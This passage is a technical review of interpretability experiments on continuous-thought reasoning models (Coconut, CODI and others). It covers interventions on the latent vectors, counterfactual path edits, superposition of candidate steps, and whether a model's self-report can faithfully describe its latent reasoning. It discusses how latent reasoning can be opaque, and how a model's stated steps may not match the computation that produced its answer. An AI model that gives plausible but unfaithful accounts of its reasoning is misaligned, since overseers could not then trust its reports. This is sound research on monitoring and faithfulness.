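To separate the effect of training from the effect of the vectors, Dilgren and Wiegreffe borrowed a method from the researchers who ran the team experiment. They trained single models that can answer directly, with written steps, or with continuous thoughts, depending on which markers follow the question. All three modes share the same weights and the same training data, so any difference between them comes from what the model does at the time of answering. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

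| Model | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, latent | Arithmetic, direct | Arithmetic, latent | Arithmetic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

A GPT-2 trained on the traces answers ProsQA questions directly with 94.2% accuracy, and adding continuous thoughts doesn't change that. So most of Coconut's apparent advantage on this task comes from its training.

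The arithmetic columns are harder to interpret. The latent mode clearly beats direct answering only for CODI on GPT-2, which seems to contradict the large drops in accuracy from overwriting the vectors. Even the direction of the difference isn't consistent, since a separate three-mode CODI trained on Llama in the team experiment did better in the latent mode, at 41.6% against 36.7%. A model may rely on its vectors when training has given it no other way to reach the answer, and rely on them less once it has also practised answering directly. Training in three modes may also produce worse continuous thoughts. CODI on Llama gets 33.7% in the latent mode here but 56.0% when it is trained in the usual way. The overwriting test is better evidence about the standard models, because it uses them unchanged.

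### Placeholder tokens in place of vectors

As a control, Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Coconut's curriculum, but at each latent position they gave the model a placeholder token instead of feeding back its last hidden state. The token's learned embedding is the same for every problem. The model can still attend to the question from those positions, so its hidden states there can contain information about the problem.

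On the graph task (ProsQA-style problems), the probability Coconut gives to names on the correct path rises with each vector, while the spread of candidates narrows. Hao and colleagues took a similar pattern as a sign that the model searches the network outwards from Tom. The placeholder model shows this pattern too, but the Coconut variant that mixes in examples from other stages, which does feed its vectors back, shows the reverse. On arithmetic, numbers from the gold trace appeared in logit lens readouts more often for the placeholder model than for CODI, although the placeholder model solves far fewer problems. Plain GPT-2, with no training on either task, showed almost none of these patterns, so the readouts do not produce them in every model.

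Then they removed the thoughts altogether at test time. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for their GPT-2 models:

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

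Without its continuous thoughts, Coconut loses 0.2 points on the graph task and more than three quarters of its accuracy on arithmetic, where it falls to 7.7%. That is close to the 7% or so that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got by putting average vectors into their own Coconut model. The mixed-stage model, by contrast, does better at arithmetic without its thoughts. Its training included examples with all the steps written out, so it may go back to writing them when it has no vectors. Its 39.1% accuracy is not far from the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained only on written steps.

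Removing a part and seeing no change doesn't prove that the part was unused, because networks often have several routes to the same answer and one can take over when another is missing. Patching is a more direct test because it replaces the vectors instead of removing them. When Aswal and colleagues ran the graph task on question B and inserted the thoughts from question A, the output did not move towards A's at all, whereas inserting A's hidden states at the question's positions largely restored A's output. On arithmetic, in both Coconut and CODI, inserting all of A's thoughts together restored A's output better than patching any other set of positions, though patching single vectors had only small effects.

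They also tested whether latent thoughts that normally have no effect on the answer can affect it. For each latent position, they used gradients to find the directions along which changing the vector would most affect the model's error, then erased or amplified its component along those directions. On the graph task, erasing that component did not hurt performance, but amplifying it by factors of up to 100 changed the answers of Coconut and the placeholder model far more often than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic, erasing the sensitive directions hurt every model's performance, while erasing random ones had no effect.

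From this, they conclude that influence is graded. A continuous thought can have a large effect on the answer, a small one, or one that appears only when someone amplifies part of it, so "used" and "unused" are too coarse. That seems right about what the vectors could do, but it shows less about what they do in a normal run because, as the researchers acknowledge, a vector amplified 50 or 100 times is far outside anything the model sees in ordinary use. In normal runs on the graph task, the thoughts of Coconut and CODI barely change from one step to the next, and copying the previous vector predicts the next one about as well as any model the researchers fitted.

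They describe continuous thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Written reasoning is at least addressed to a reader, even when it misleads, whereas nothing in a continuous thought has to correspond to a step a person would recognize. Their evidence comes from small models with six thoughts each. They also trained a separate model for each task, so some of the difference between the tasks may come from the training.

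### Changing the path to the answer

Another test changes the question instead of the vectors. In Tom's problem, the path to the answer ends with "Every brimpus is a lempus". Changing that sentence to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" makes scrompus the right answer, and a model that follows the path should now choose it. Jin and colleagues made edits like this to ProsQA problems and used a search program to confirm that each edit left a path to the other option but none to the old answer. They found a working edit for 405 of the 500 test problems. The other 95 have extra paths that no single edit can block.

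They call the resulting measure counterfactual responsiveness. Of the problems that a model answers correctly before the edit, it is the share that the model also answers correctly afterwards:

CFR = P(new answer on the edited problem | correct answer on the original)

A model that always follows the path scores 1, and a model that ignores the edit scores 0.

As Coconut's training on GPT-2 went from two continuous thoughts to three, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% and responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Much of the drop happened in the first epoch with three continuous thoughts. Just before that epoch, the model got both versions right in 220 of the 405 pairs and kept the old answer in 41. One epoch later, it got both right in 128 and kept the old answer in 157. Responsiveness also fell this way in two more training runs with different random seeds. At the checkpoint with the best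 validation accuracy, Coconut's responsiveness was 16.6%, against 72.5% for a GPT-2 that writes its steps. CODI's responsiveness was never high, and it was 3.8% at its own best checkpoint.

The model trained to answer directly was right on about 80% of the original problems but had a responsiveness of only 0.3%. So a GPT-2 can do well on ProsQA using cues that have almost nothing to do with the path.

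Edited problems might just confuse the models, so Jin and colleagues also tested edits that leave the answer unchanged, using the same 345 problems for both kinds. Late in training, Coconut got 96.8% right after these edits and 20.9% right after edits that change the answer. This rules out a general failure on edited text, but a model that ignored every edit would also do well when the answer stays the same.

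Responsiveness describes the whole model, which could follow the path perfectly without using its vectors. Jin and colleagues therefore also replaced the vectors with random noise of the same size. This changed 13.9% of Coconut's ProsQA answers early in the curriculum and none by the end. Swapping vectors between the original and edited versions of a problem changed 2 of 2,430 answers.

The same procedure on arithmetic shows that whether the vectors affect the answer depends on more than the task. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model to produce numerical answers to school problems and another to choose between two options for the same problems. Replacing the vectors with noise changed 64% of the open-ended model's answers early in training and 87% at the end. For the two-option model, the share fell from 32% to 10%. Compared with written reasoning, the two-option model scored four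 points higher and the open-ended model nine points lower. The two-option model's lower sensitivity to noise fits the results on ProsQA, which also offers two options, since choosing between two given answers leaves more room for shortcuts than producing a number. But the two models started from different checkpoints, so the answer format may not explain all of the difference.

### Giving the replaced steps a target again

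Responsiveness falls as continuous thoughts replace written steps, and Jin and colleagues tested whether the replacement causes the fall. They kept Coconut at two continuous thoughts for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69%, so the extra training alone did not reduce it. It then dropped from 65% to 44% in the first epoch with a third continuous thought.

Jin and colleagues also restored a text target for each replaced step. They trained the vector that replaces step j to predict, through the output layer, the first token of the name that step j reaches. In the Tom example, the vector replacing "Every terpus is a brimpus" would have to predict the start of "brimpus". With this change, responsiveness at the end of the curriculum was 30% instead of 10%, and accuracy was 96% instead of 90%. It did not prevent the initial loss, but it helped from the fourth stage onwards.

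Mixing in earlier examples with some written steps had no effect when the model used only vectors. When the model used two vectors and wrote the remaining steps, mixing raised responsiveness from 10% to 53% but lowered accuracy somewhat. Neither change brought the fully latent model close to the 72.5% of written reasoning.

The supervised vectors suggest that a correct readout may not mean the answer depends on the vector. Training makes each of them encode the name of its step, so the logit lens should find the right name far more often than before. Yet when the path changes, the model still doesn't switch to the new answer in about 70% of the problems it first gets right.

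### Larger models

Chang and colleagues concluded from their linear map that continuous thoughts faithfully encode the reasoning steps, but the results of their interventions on the vectors are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They studied Coconut and CODI models with three to eight billion parameters but don't specify which of these produced the intervention figures.

Removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of the answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Replacing a problem's vectors with all of another problem's vectors changed only 2.5%. When Chang and colleagues transplanted written reasoning in the same way, 95% of the answers changed. If the vectors carried the steps that led to the answer, swapping in another problem's vectors should change at least as many answers as removing them. It changed fewer, which suggests that for most problems the model mainly needs typical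 vectors in those positions, even if they come from another problem.

Chang and colleagues interpret the transplant more favourably. They call it a transfer of the donor problem's plan, because a measure of movement towards the donor's answer was 48.3% for vectors and 30.0% for written reasoning. But the shifts were tiny, and if that measure is the share of cases in which the output shifted towards the donor's answer, random shifts would also give about 48%.

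Their targeted edits had larger effects. Turning an early vector slightly towards one taken from a similar solved problem changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it slightly in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. The second edit requires knowing the correct answer in advance. It shows that changing the vector can change the output, as amplifying directions did in the graph task, but it does not show what the unedited vector contributed.

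Here, "faithful" can only mean that the vectors resemble written steps. A self-report based on the vectors could list sensible steps that had little effect on the answer.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. In one test, they swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of answers, depending on the model. Swapping continuous thoughts changed 8% to 23% and lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points.

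In another test, researchers trained probes to recognize a cheerful persona in the hidden states and shifted the states just far enough to change the probe's classification. GPT-4o then judged whether the replies matched the persona. For Llama 3 8B, shifting the written steps raised the success rate from 26% to 100%, and shifting the continuous thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%.

Zhang and colleagues describe Coconut's vectors as uninterpretable placeholders, which is fair for the models they tested, but their set-up favours that result. They fine-tuned the models on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that small models don't need their vectors, then tested them on exam questions and personas. Nothing in that training would lead a vector to carry knowledge of chemistry or a trait such as cheerfulness. The comparison is also uneven, because a written explanation has many more positions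 to disturb than Coconut's five vectors. The study is therefore weak evidence about models trained on arithmetic, where the case that the vectors help produce the answer is strongest.

### A chess model with the same thoughts for every board

The clearest example of vectors that hold nothing about the problem comes from chess. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to analyse a position in five written sections and then give a move. A Coconut-style curriculum replaced the first two sections with four continuous thoughts and left the other three as text. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its outputs, then rewarded the model for legal moves and, among those, for good ones. On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the moves did not get any stronger.

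Kshirsagar ran the same interventions before and after the reinforcement learning:

| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before, % | Legal moves after, % |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector from 30 other boards | 48 | 58 |
| Random noise of the usual size | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The 58% is a second run of the model that scored 61%. Neither noise nor an average over other boards did any harm, because the vectors were nearly identical from board to board. Their average cosine similarity across different boards was 0.992, both before and after the reinforcement learning. The four vectors do differ from one another, so the model learned a fixed pattern of four steps and repeats it for every position.

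Kshirsagar also read the vectors with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a state in a middle layer would affect the final layer, then applies the output layer. On ordinary written chess analysis, the lens identified the piece the model was about to name 94% of the time. On the continuous thoughts, it returned mostly incoherent tokens.

Using zeros nearly destroyed the model's play, most likely because they are as unfamiliar an input here as they were for CODI on ProsQA. Chang and colleagues' comparison between removing and transplanting vectors needs the same caution, since removal also creates an unfamiliar input.

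The result comes from one training run, and the model still writes three sections of analysis after its vectors, where it can do any work specific to the board. Kshirsagar also discusses a counterexample from mathematics, in which Switch, a Coconut-style model with eight billion parameters, was tested on problems it had solved with its latent steps. Replacing its vectors with random ones of the usual size lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19, so the content of the vectors did matter on those problems.

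### What an accurate self-report would contain

If Coconut on GPT-2 had to explain its answer to Tom's problem, it could write "Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every brimpus is a lempus". This proof is valid, but it probably doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. An accurate report would state that the answer came from the question, that the vectors made no difference, and that the model may not have followed these steps at all. If the answer is still lempus after the edit to the last link, the model was relying on some other cue, and the report would have to name it. Solving the problem again would never reveal that cue, because it only reproduces the steps.

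For the team problem, a good report from CODI on Llama could resemble an ordinary worked solution. It would list the 8 and the 16 as values that the vectors held and the answer depended on, and place the final addition after the latent phase. It would also have to mention that the model can do part of the calculation directly from the question. For Coconut on the same Llama model, the vectors raise accuracy by only about six points, so on many problems it would be accurate to report that they changed nothing, even where a gold trace is readable in them.

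The chess model's vectors held a fixed pattern with no information about this position, so they would contribute the same thing to its report for every board. Any reasons for the move would have to come from the board and the written sections.

In Chang and colleagues' models, removing the vectors changes about one answer in ten, so a correct report of their effect would have to differ between those problems and the rest. The wording of a report would not show which kind of problem it described, so checking it would require intervening on the vectors for the same problem.

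## Several reasoning paths in one vector, and how to describe them

Each readable vector so far has held one value, such as the 8 or the 16 in the team problem. Hao and colleagues claim that a single continuous thought in Coconut can hold several possible next steps at once, each with its own weight. Researchers call this superposition. Where it occurs, an accurate description has to name the alternatives and give some idea of their weights.

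Any hidden state gives several words some probability. A model that reasons in writing feeds back only the word it picks, while a continuous thought can carry the other candidates into the next step. Evidence for superposition therefore has to show that the model carries the other candidates into later steps and uses them there.

### Four possible steps for Alex

One ProsQA problem starts from Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. The answer, bompus, lies further along the network of categories. A GPT-2 that writes out its steps hit a dead end and invented a link. Coconut ended at an irrelevant category with one vector and found the answer with two.

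Hao and colleagues wanted to know which of the four options the first vector left open. They made the model leave the latent phase after one vector and write the next step, which always has the form "Every ... is a ...". The probability of each name in the first gap shows how likely the model was to continue from that name. The probabilities were 0.33 for lempus, 0.32 for grimpus, 0.16 for zhorpus and 0.01 for sterpus. After two vectors, most of the probability was on a single name, rorpus. Across the test set, the second and third candidates had substantial probability after the first vector and much less after the second.

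The researchers compare this to breadth-first search, which examines every option one link away, then every option two links away, and so on. Coconut's version is more selective, since Sterpus, a dead end, had already lost nearly all its weight. In general, the model judged names close to a dead end more accurately than names with many links still ahead. On this account, extra vectors help because they postpone the decision until the remaining options are easy to judge.

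But the four numbers are computed from what the model would write next, and the model still has access to the whole question at that point. They describe the model's state after one vector, and the vector itself may have contributed little to it. The GPT-2 with placeholder tokens, which feeds no vectors back, shows a similar narrowing from step to step.

Hao and colleagues also give one arithmetic example, a problem whose solution is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Under the logit lens, the first vector's top tokens include "180" and "9", the results of the two possible first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. The token list would look the same whether the vector holds 9 and 180 as alternative first results or holds both because the model has computed both.

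### A vector that contains every name within reach

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out exactly how a vector could hold many candidates. They designed a two-layer model, choosing its parameters by hand, and proved that it solves problems like Tom's. In their design, the embedding of each name has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The inner product of two embeddings (multiply matching entries, then add up the results) is therefore 1 for a name with itself and 0 for two different names. After c steps, the continuous thought is

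z_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ_(v in V_c) u_v

where V_c is the set of names that the starting point can reach in at most c links, |V_c| is the size of that set, and u_v is the embedding of name v. To find out whether a name is in the vector, a researcher takes the inner product of the two. The result is 1/√|V_c| if the name is there and 0 if it isn't.

Tom's full problem says that Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, that every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus, and so on. Applied to this problem, the design gives:

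| Step | Names that enter the vector | Total names | Inner product with each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tom | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 7 | 0.38 |
| 3 | lempus, yerpus | 9 | 0.33 |

In each step, the first layer copies the two names in every statement to a marker at the end of that statement. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every statement whose first name it already contains and adds the second name. A small network then removes names with very low weights and makes the other weights equal. The model answers with the option that has the larger inner product with the last vector, which is lempus (0.33, compared with 0 for scrompus).

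With continuous thoughts, the number of steps is at most D, the greatest distance between two names in the network. For written reasoning in a model with a fixed number of layers, the best known method needs on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of names. ProsQA's networks average 23 names, which makes n² 529, while the shortest path averages fewer than four links. The written method needs the extra steps because it tries one branch at a time and goes back. Written reasoning can be just as short when the model can already pick the right branch. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs on the order of n² steps, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

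They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on the ProsQA problems with three or four links, giving each name its own token. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts and about 75% with written steps, no more than with no steps at all. A 12-layer model with written steps reached 83%. As in the design, the trained vectors had higher inner products with names within reach than with the others. The weights weren't equal, though, as newly reached names scored higher than older ones and names on the gold path scored highest.

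The model's attention is also higher on the gold path, and the gap grows as the reasoning goes on. At the first step, statements on the gold path had an average attention score of 2.54, against 2.12 for all statements that start from a reachable name. At the fourth step, the scores were 2.23 and 0.29. Attention is spread over several branches in the early steps, and by the end most of it is on one.

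Even in the hand-built design, calling the vector a superposition of reasoning paths is slightly imprecise, because it contains names but not the links between them. Tom's third vector doesn't record that lempus came from brimpus. To work that out, a reader would also need the second vector and the question, which together show that lempus first appears in the third vector and that brimpus is the only name in the second that leads to it.

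### Why one demonstrated path is enough

Coconut's training shows the model one path per problem, so it is not obvious why the other branches should stay in the vector. In a follow-up with a simplified model, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, traced this to a single number, μ. It measures how strongly the current vector attends to statements that start from a name it contains. If λ_v is the weight of name v in the current vector, its weight in the next one is

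β_v = λ_v + μ Σ_u λ_u

where the sum runs over the names u in the current vector that link to v. A name that several others lead to collects weight from all of them, so a large μ favours heavily linked names whether or not they lead to the answer.

During training, μ changes in proportion to d_next − F(μ). Here d_next is the number of links from names in the vector to the next name on the gold path, and F(μ) is the average number of such links over all names, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each name. As μ grows, heavily linked names gain probability and F rises. If the next name on the gold path isn't the most heavily linked one, F eventually reaches d_next and μ stops growing, so the less heavily linked names keep a share of the weight. If the next name is the most heavily linked, μ grows without limit.

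Zhu and colleagues checked this on a two-layer model that reached 96.2% accuracy. Their stand-in for μ rose for about 125 epochs and then levelled off, but it kept rising when they changed the training to reward any name within reach. After training with only two vectors, the model also expanded the search correctly at the third and fourth steps.

The formula also shows that a weight doesn't estimate how promising a name is. In Tom's problem, terpus and gerpus both lead to lorpus, while only terpus leads to fompus. If all the names in the second vector have a weight of 1 and μ is 1, then in the third vector lorpus has a weight of 3, fompus 2 and lempus 1, even though lorpus is a dead end and lempus is the answer. The model can still answer correctly because it separately raises the scores of the two options in the question, and lempus is the only one of them with a weight in the vector.

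### Pretrained models mostly drop the alternatives

The models in both studies started from random parameters. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach looked for superposition in three kinds of model and found it only in the kind that started from random parameters.

The researchers first tested ordinary pretrained models with Soft Thinking, a method that requires no training. Instead of picking a word, it feeds the model a mixture of word embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave those words. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the logit lens showed nearly the same spread of candidate words at each layer as in normal written reasoning. Replacing one mixture with the embedding of its top word hardly changed the model's hidden states, and the average cosine similarity between the states before and after was 0.996. The mixtures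 were already lopsided, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.18, about the same as for two words weighted 95% and 5%. But even when the researchers gave 3, 10 or 15 words equal weights, the middle layers processed the mixture almost like its top word. Many of the mixtures combined words such as "(" and "{", which has more to do with formatting than with how to solve the problem.

They attribute the collapse to pretraining, which evidently teaches a model to settle on one next word. The developers of Pythia-1B released copies of the model saved at many points during training. Early copies kept a wide spread of predictions for an equal mixture, and the spread at the final layer shrank steadily as pretraining went on. A network with random parameters also kept a wide spread.

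The second kind of model was GPT-2 trained with Coconut on ProsQA. The researchers used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the correct next name, its wrong neighbours and the final answer. In a GPT-2 that writes out its steps, the correct next name had the highest probability of these until the last step. In Coconut, the final answer had the highest probability from the start, before the model had produced any vectors. In the newest version of the paper, Coconut's accuracy is 99.0% both with and without its vectors, scored by which of the two options the model gives the higher probability. An earlier version let the model write its answer freely and reported 96.6% without vectors. Three SmolLM2 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lost at most 1.0 point without their vectors.

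Like the earlier removal tests, this suggests that Coconut doesn't need its vectors to find the answer. It doesn't necessarily contradict the numbers for Alex, because Hao and colleagues measured what the model would write, and a model that already has the answer can still be unsure which step to write first.

The third kind was a small model trained from scratch on a version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. The correct next name had the largest share at each step, but wrong neighbours kept a substantial share. One two-layer model of this kind scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them, and the averages over three runs were 96.0% and 30.9%. Both scores without vectors are below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing the vectors probably also disrupts the model, and the drop overstates how much information they carry.

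The explanation for when superposition appears has changed between versions. The researchers first blamed capacity, arguing that larger models are more likely to learn shortcuts. The newest version points to the width of the vectors. To separate width from size, the researchers built four models with about 15 million parameters each, trading width for depth, and averaged three runs of each:

| Layers | Entries per vector | Accuracy with vectors, % | Accuracy without vectors, % |
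|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

Width plausibly matters because names are harder to tell apart in a narrow vector. If the embeddings pointed in random directions, a name missing from a vector with d entries would still have an inner product of around 1/√d with it by chance. That is 0.04 for 768 entries but 0.18 for 32, which is much closer to the 0.33 for names that are in Tom's third vector. The two-layer models needed more width than this estimate suggests. They got only 67.1% with 128 entries and passed 90% at 384.

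Deeper models also seem to rely less on the vectors. With the width fixed at 768, removing the vectors lowered the scores of two-layer models by 65 points on average but those of 12-layer models by only 17, with large differences between runs.

The clearest evidence of superposition comes from models with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, which couldn't write a sentence about their reasoning. The pretrained models had the language to do so but showed little sign of representing several reasoning paths at once.

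### Two findings that point the other way

Li, Bai and colleagues looked for competing answers in pretrained models, in the last part of *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They ran Coconut and CODI models several times on each question with some randomness and kept the questions that produced both answers. At each latent step, they estimated the probabilities of the two answers and took the smaller one as a superposition score:

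SS(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t))

The superposition score is 0 when the model is certain and 0.5 when the answers are equally likely. Li and colleagues measured it in two ways. When they scored the answers in a fixed answer template, the superposition score was low from the first step, so the model already leaned clearly towards one answer. When they read next-word probabilities from each vector in a separate hand-written context, the superposition score was much higher and fell only at the last step. CODI models had higher superposition scores than Coconut models on this second measure.

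They conclude that the vectors keep support for the other answer after the output has settled. That is possible, but a vector that contains no information about the question could also give "yes" and "no" about equal probabilities, and so get the highest possible score. The late drop would then mark the point where the answer first enters the vector. The method also selects questions on which the model is unsure, so it can't show how common competing answers are.

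Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, trained pretrained models to use mixtures of words. Their method, Latent-SFT, defines each continuous thought as a weighted sum of word embeddings:

z = Σ_i α_i e_i

The weights α_i are the probabilities that the output layer gives each word. To create examples, a copy of the model reads a solution and compresses it into one such vector for every two or four tokens. Training requires the vectors to contain enough information for the model to write the rest of the solution without seeing the earlier steps. A second stage trains the model to produce the same weights on its own, with random noise added so that it doesn't memorize them.

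A pretrained model can learn to work with mixtures, even if it collapses them without such training. On school arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct got 52.4% with about 13 mixture vectors per problem, 49.4% with about 70 tokens of written reasoning, and 41.1% with raw hidden states in place of the mixtures. On harder competition-style problems, a seven-billion-parameter model got 79.8% with mixtures, 73.8% with written reasoning, and 67.8% with raw hidden states.

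It is less certain whether these mixtures contain alternative solutions. Deng and colleagues collected several valid solutions to each arithmetic problem and measured how evenly the vectors' weights supported them. On average, the support was spread over three or four solutions, and the second-ranked solution had more than 0.6 times the support of the first. However, different solutions often share steps. In the paper's example, two solutions both include 20 × 0.5 = 10 and 10 × 10/100 = 1, so a vector that contains the intermediate result 10 fits both.

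Compression makes the result even harder to interpret. Each vector has to represent at least two tokens of one solution, and Deng and colleagues found that its most probable words usually include several of those tokens. If a vector gives high probability to both 3 and 5 because the step is 3 + 5, the two numbers are parts of the same step rather than competing alternatives.

### Reporting a mixture

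Suppose a vector holds three candidate steps, A, B and C, with illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the steps' embeddings are at right angles to one another, as in Zhu and colleagues' design, the inner product of the vector with each embedding gives that step's weight exactly.

The logit lens returns something else, because it passes the scores through softmax. Suppose the output layer multiplies each inner product by 10, so the scores are 5, 3 and 2. Counting only the three candidates, the probability of A is

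e^5 / (e^5 + e^3 + e^2) = 148.4 / 175.9 = 0.84

and B and C get 0.11 and 0.04. The order is right, but A now looks nearly certain when it has only half the weight. A researcher who knew the scale factor could undo the distortion. The natural logarithm of 0.84/0.11 is about 2, and dividing by 10 gives 0.2, the difference between the weights of A and B. In a real model, the scale varies from word to word and the embeddings aren't at right angles, so the correction would be rough at best.

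Now suppose the model reports on the vector itself. If it always writes the most probable word, it names A every time and leaves out half the weight. Sampling, which picks words at random according to their probabilities, does better over many reports. If each report names one candidate with a chance equal to its weight, the chance that ten reports all miss C is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the chances follow the logit lens instead, it is about 65%:

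| How the model picks a candidate | Chance of A, B, C in one report | Ten reports never mention C |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 1, 0, 0 | 100% |
| By the weights in the vector | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 11% |
| By the logit lens probabilities | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 65% |

Even in the second row, no single report describes the mixture, so someone has to collect all ten and count. The count still wouldn't show whether the variety came from the vectors, because a model that ignored them and solved the problem again ten times could also give different first steps.

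A report that lists the candidates avoids most of this, and it is short. "A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2" takes perhaps a dozen tokens. In principle, two could be enough. Specifying three of 23 names and their weights to the nearest tenth takes about 20 bits, and one token from GPT-2's vocabulary can carry up to 15.6. The nine names in Tom's last vector would fit in one sentence.

The number of paths can grow much faster than the number of names. Ten successive choices between two options make 1,024 paths, but if the vector stores only the names reached, there are at most 20 to list. A list would be less practical for a vector like those of CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, where it takes thousands of tokens to cover 90% of the probability, though those tokens probably don't each stand for a separate step.

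Language can therefore describe a small set of candidates, but the models haven't been trained to list alternatives with weights. Coconut and CODI train on solutions that give one correct step after another, and the loss rewards a high probability for the next word in the solution. A model can learn from this to give "lempus" a probability of 0.33 and "grimpus" 0.32 as the next word without ever seeing a text that states such probabilities. If asked what its vector held, it would most likely write one of the two names, unless its training had also rewarded complete lists.

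A list also needs an explanation of what the weights mean. Hao and colleagues interpret the weights for Alex as the model's estimate of how likely each name is to lead to the answer. Tom's last vector holds eight true conclusions: he is a terpus, a brimpus, a lempus and so on. "I considered eight possibilities for Tom" would be a poor description of that vector because the names aren't competing guesses.

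The arithmetic case is less clear, because "9 or 180" and "9 and 180" describe different calculations. Patching could help distinguish them. If the model follows only the route through 9, erasing the 9 from the vector should make the answer wrong, and erasing the 180 should not. If the model follows both routes, it should still reach 540 when either number is erased, and fail only when both are.

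## The model's own description: how it could arise and how to test it

Suppose the CODI model has just answered 24 to the team problem, and someone asks what it worked out on the way. It writes "8, then 16". The logit lens shows those numbers in its third and fifth vectors, but solving the problem again would give the same result. The wording of the report therefore doesn't show whether the model read the numbers from its vectors or recomputed them.

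### From a vector to a later word

Nothing in the design of these models prevents a report from drawing on the vectors. The continuous thoughts stay in the input after the latent phase, just as written steps would. When Coconut gives its answer, its input is

question, start marker, z_1, …, z_6, end marker, answer so far

and a follow-up question would simply come next.

The model uses the vectors through attention when it produces later words. At every position, each layer computes a key, which acts as a label, and a value, which holds the content. At a later position, the layer computes a query, compares it with the keys at all earlier positions, and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. In GPT-2, each key and each value has 768 entries. Over 12 layers, six continuous thoughts make about 110,000 numbers available to later positions, compared with 4,608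 in the six vectors. In a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that a model can look up this stored material very precisely, even when the useful part is small.

Feeding the vector back also gives later words access to the top layer's output at an earlier position. They lack this access in ordinary text because attention uses only what enters each layer. Coconut makes that output the next input, so every later position can attend to it. In CODI, later words can attend only to the version that has passed through the small two-layer network, which isn't quite the vector that the logit lens decodes.

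Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be introspective. This claim is too strong for continuous thoughts, because the vectors are part of the context and the model already uses them to answer arithmetic problems.

However, using a number in a calculation is a different task from stating it. To answer the team problem, the model has to combine the 8 and the 16 to produce 24. Describing its reasoning requires it to retrieve the 8 alone, treat it as the result of an earlier step, write it down, and then do the same for the 16. Both tasks use the same information, but training has rewarded only retrieving it to calculate the answer.

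Aswal and colleagues write the probability of each answer word as a function of the question, the continuous thoughts and the words so far. The same expression covers a report. If x is the question, y the answer and r_m the m-th word of the report, the model computes

P(r_m | x, z_1, …, z_6, y, r_1, …, r_(m−1))

This expression includes both the question x and the vectors z, so it is consistent with a model that copies its report from the vectors and with one that would give the same report if every z were replaced with noise.

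### What the training leaves out

Coconut's curriculum teaches the model to write the steps that follow its vectors, never the steps that the vectors replaced. The model wrote "Tom is a terpus" at stage 0, but its input contained no vectors at that stage, so it had to get the step from the question. CODI's written mode also has no vectors in its input, and its latent mode writes no steps.

The only practice either model has had at producing the steps a report would have to cover is therefore in working them out from the question. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, left CODI out of their comparisons because it has no mechanism for explaining its vectors. Their own method trains a model to explain its vectors while the question is hidden.

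Neither method trains the model on follow-up questions. The training text ends with the answer, so a GPT-2 that has seen only problems and solutions would probably not treat "What was your second step?" as a question about itself. There is some evidence that narrow training can badly damage a model's ability to answer such questions. The LessWrong post *llms struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes two ordinary models trained to choose chess moves without any written reasoning. The models became worse at explaining anything about chess, and they lost that ability completely when the training left out ordinary instruction-following examples.

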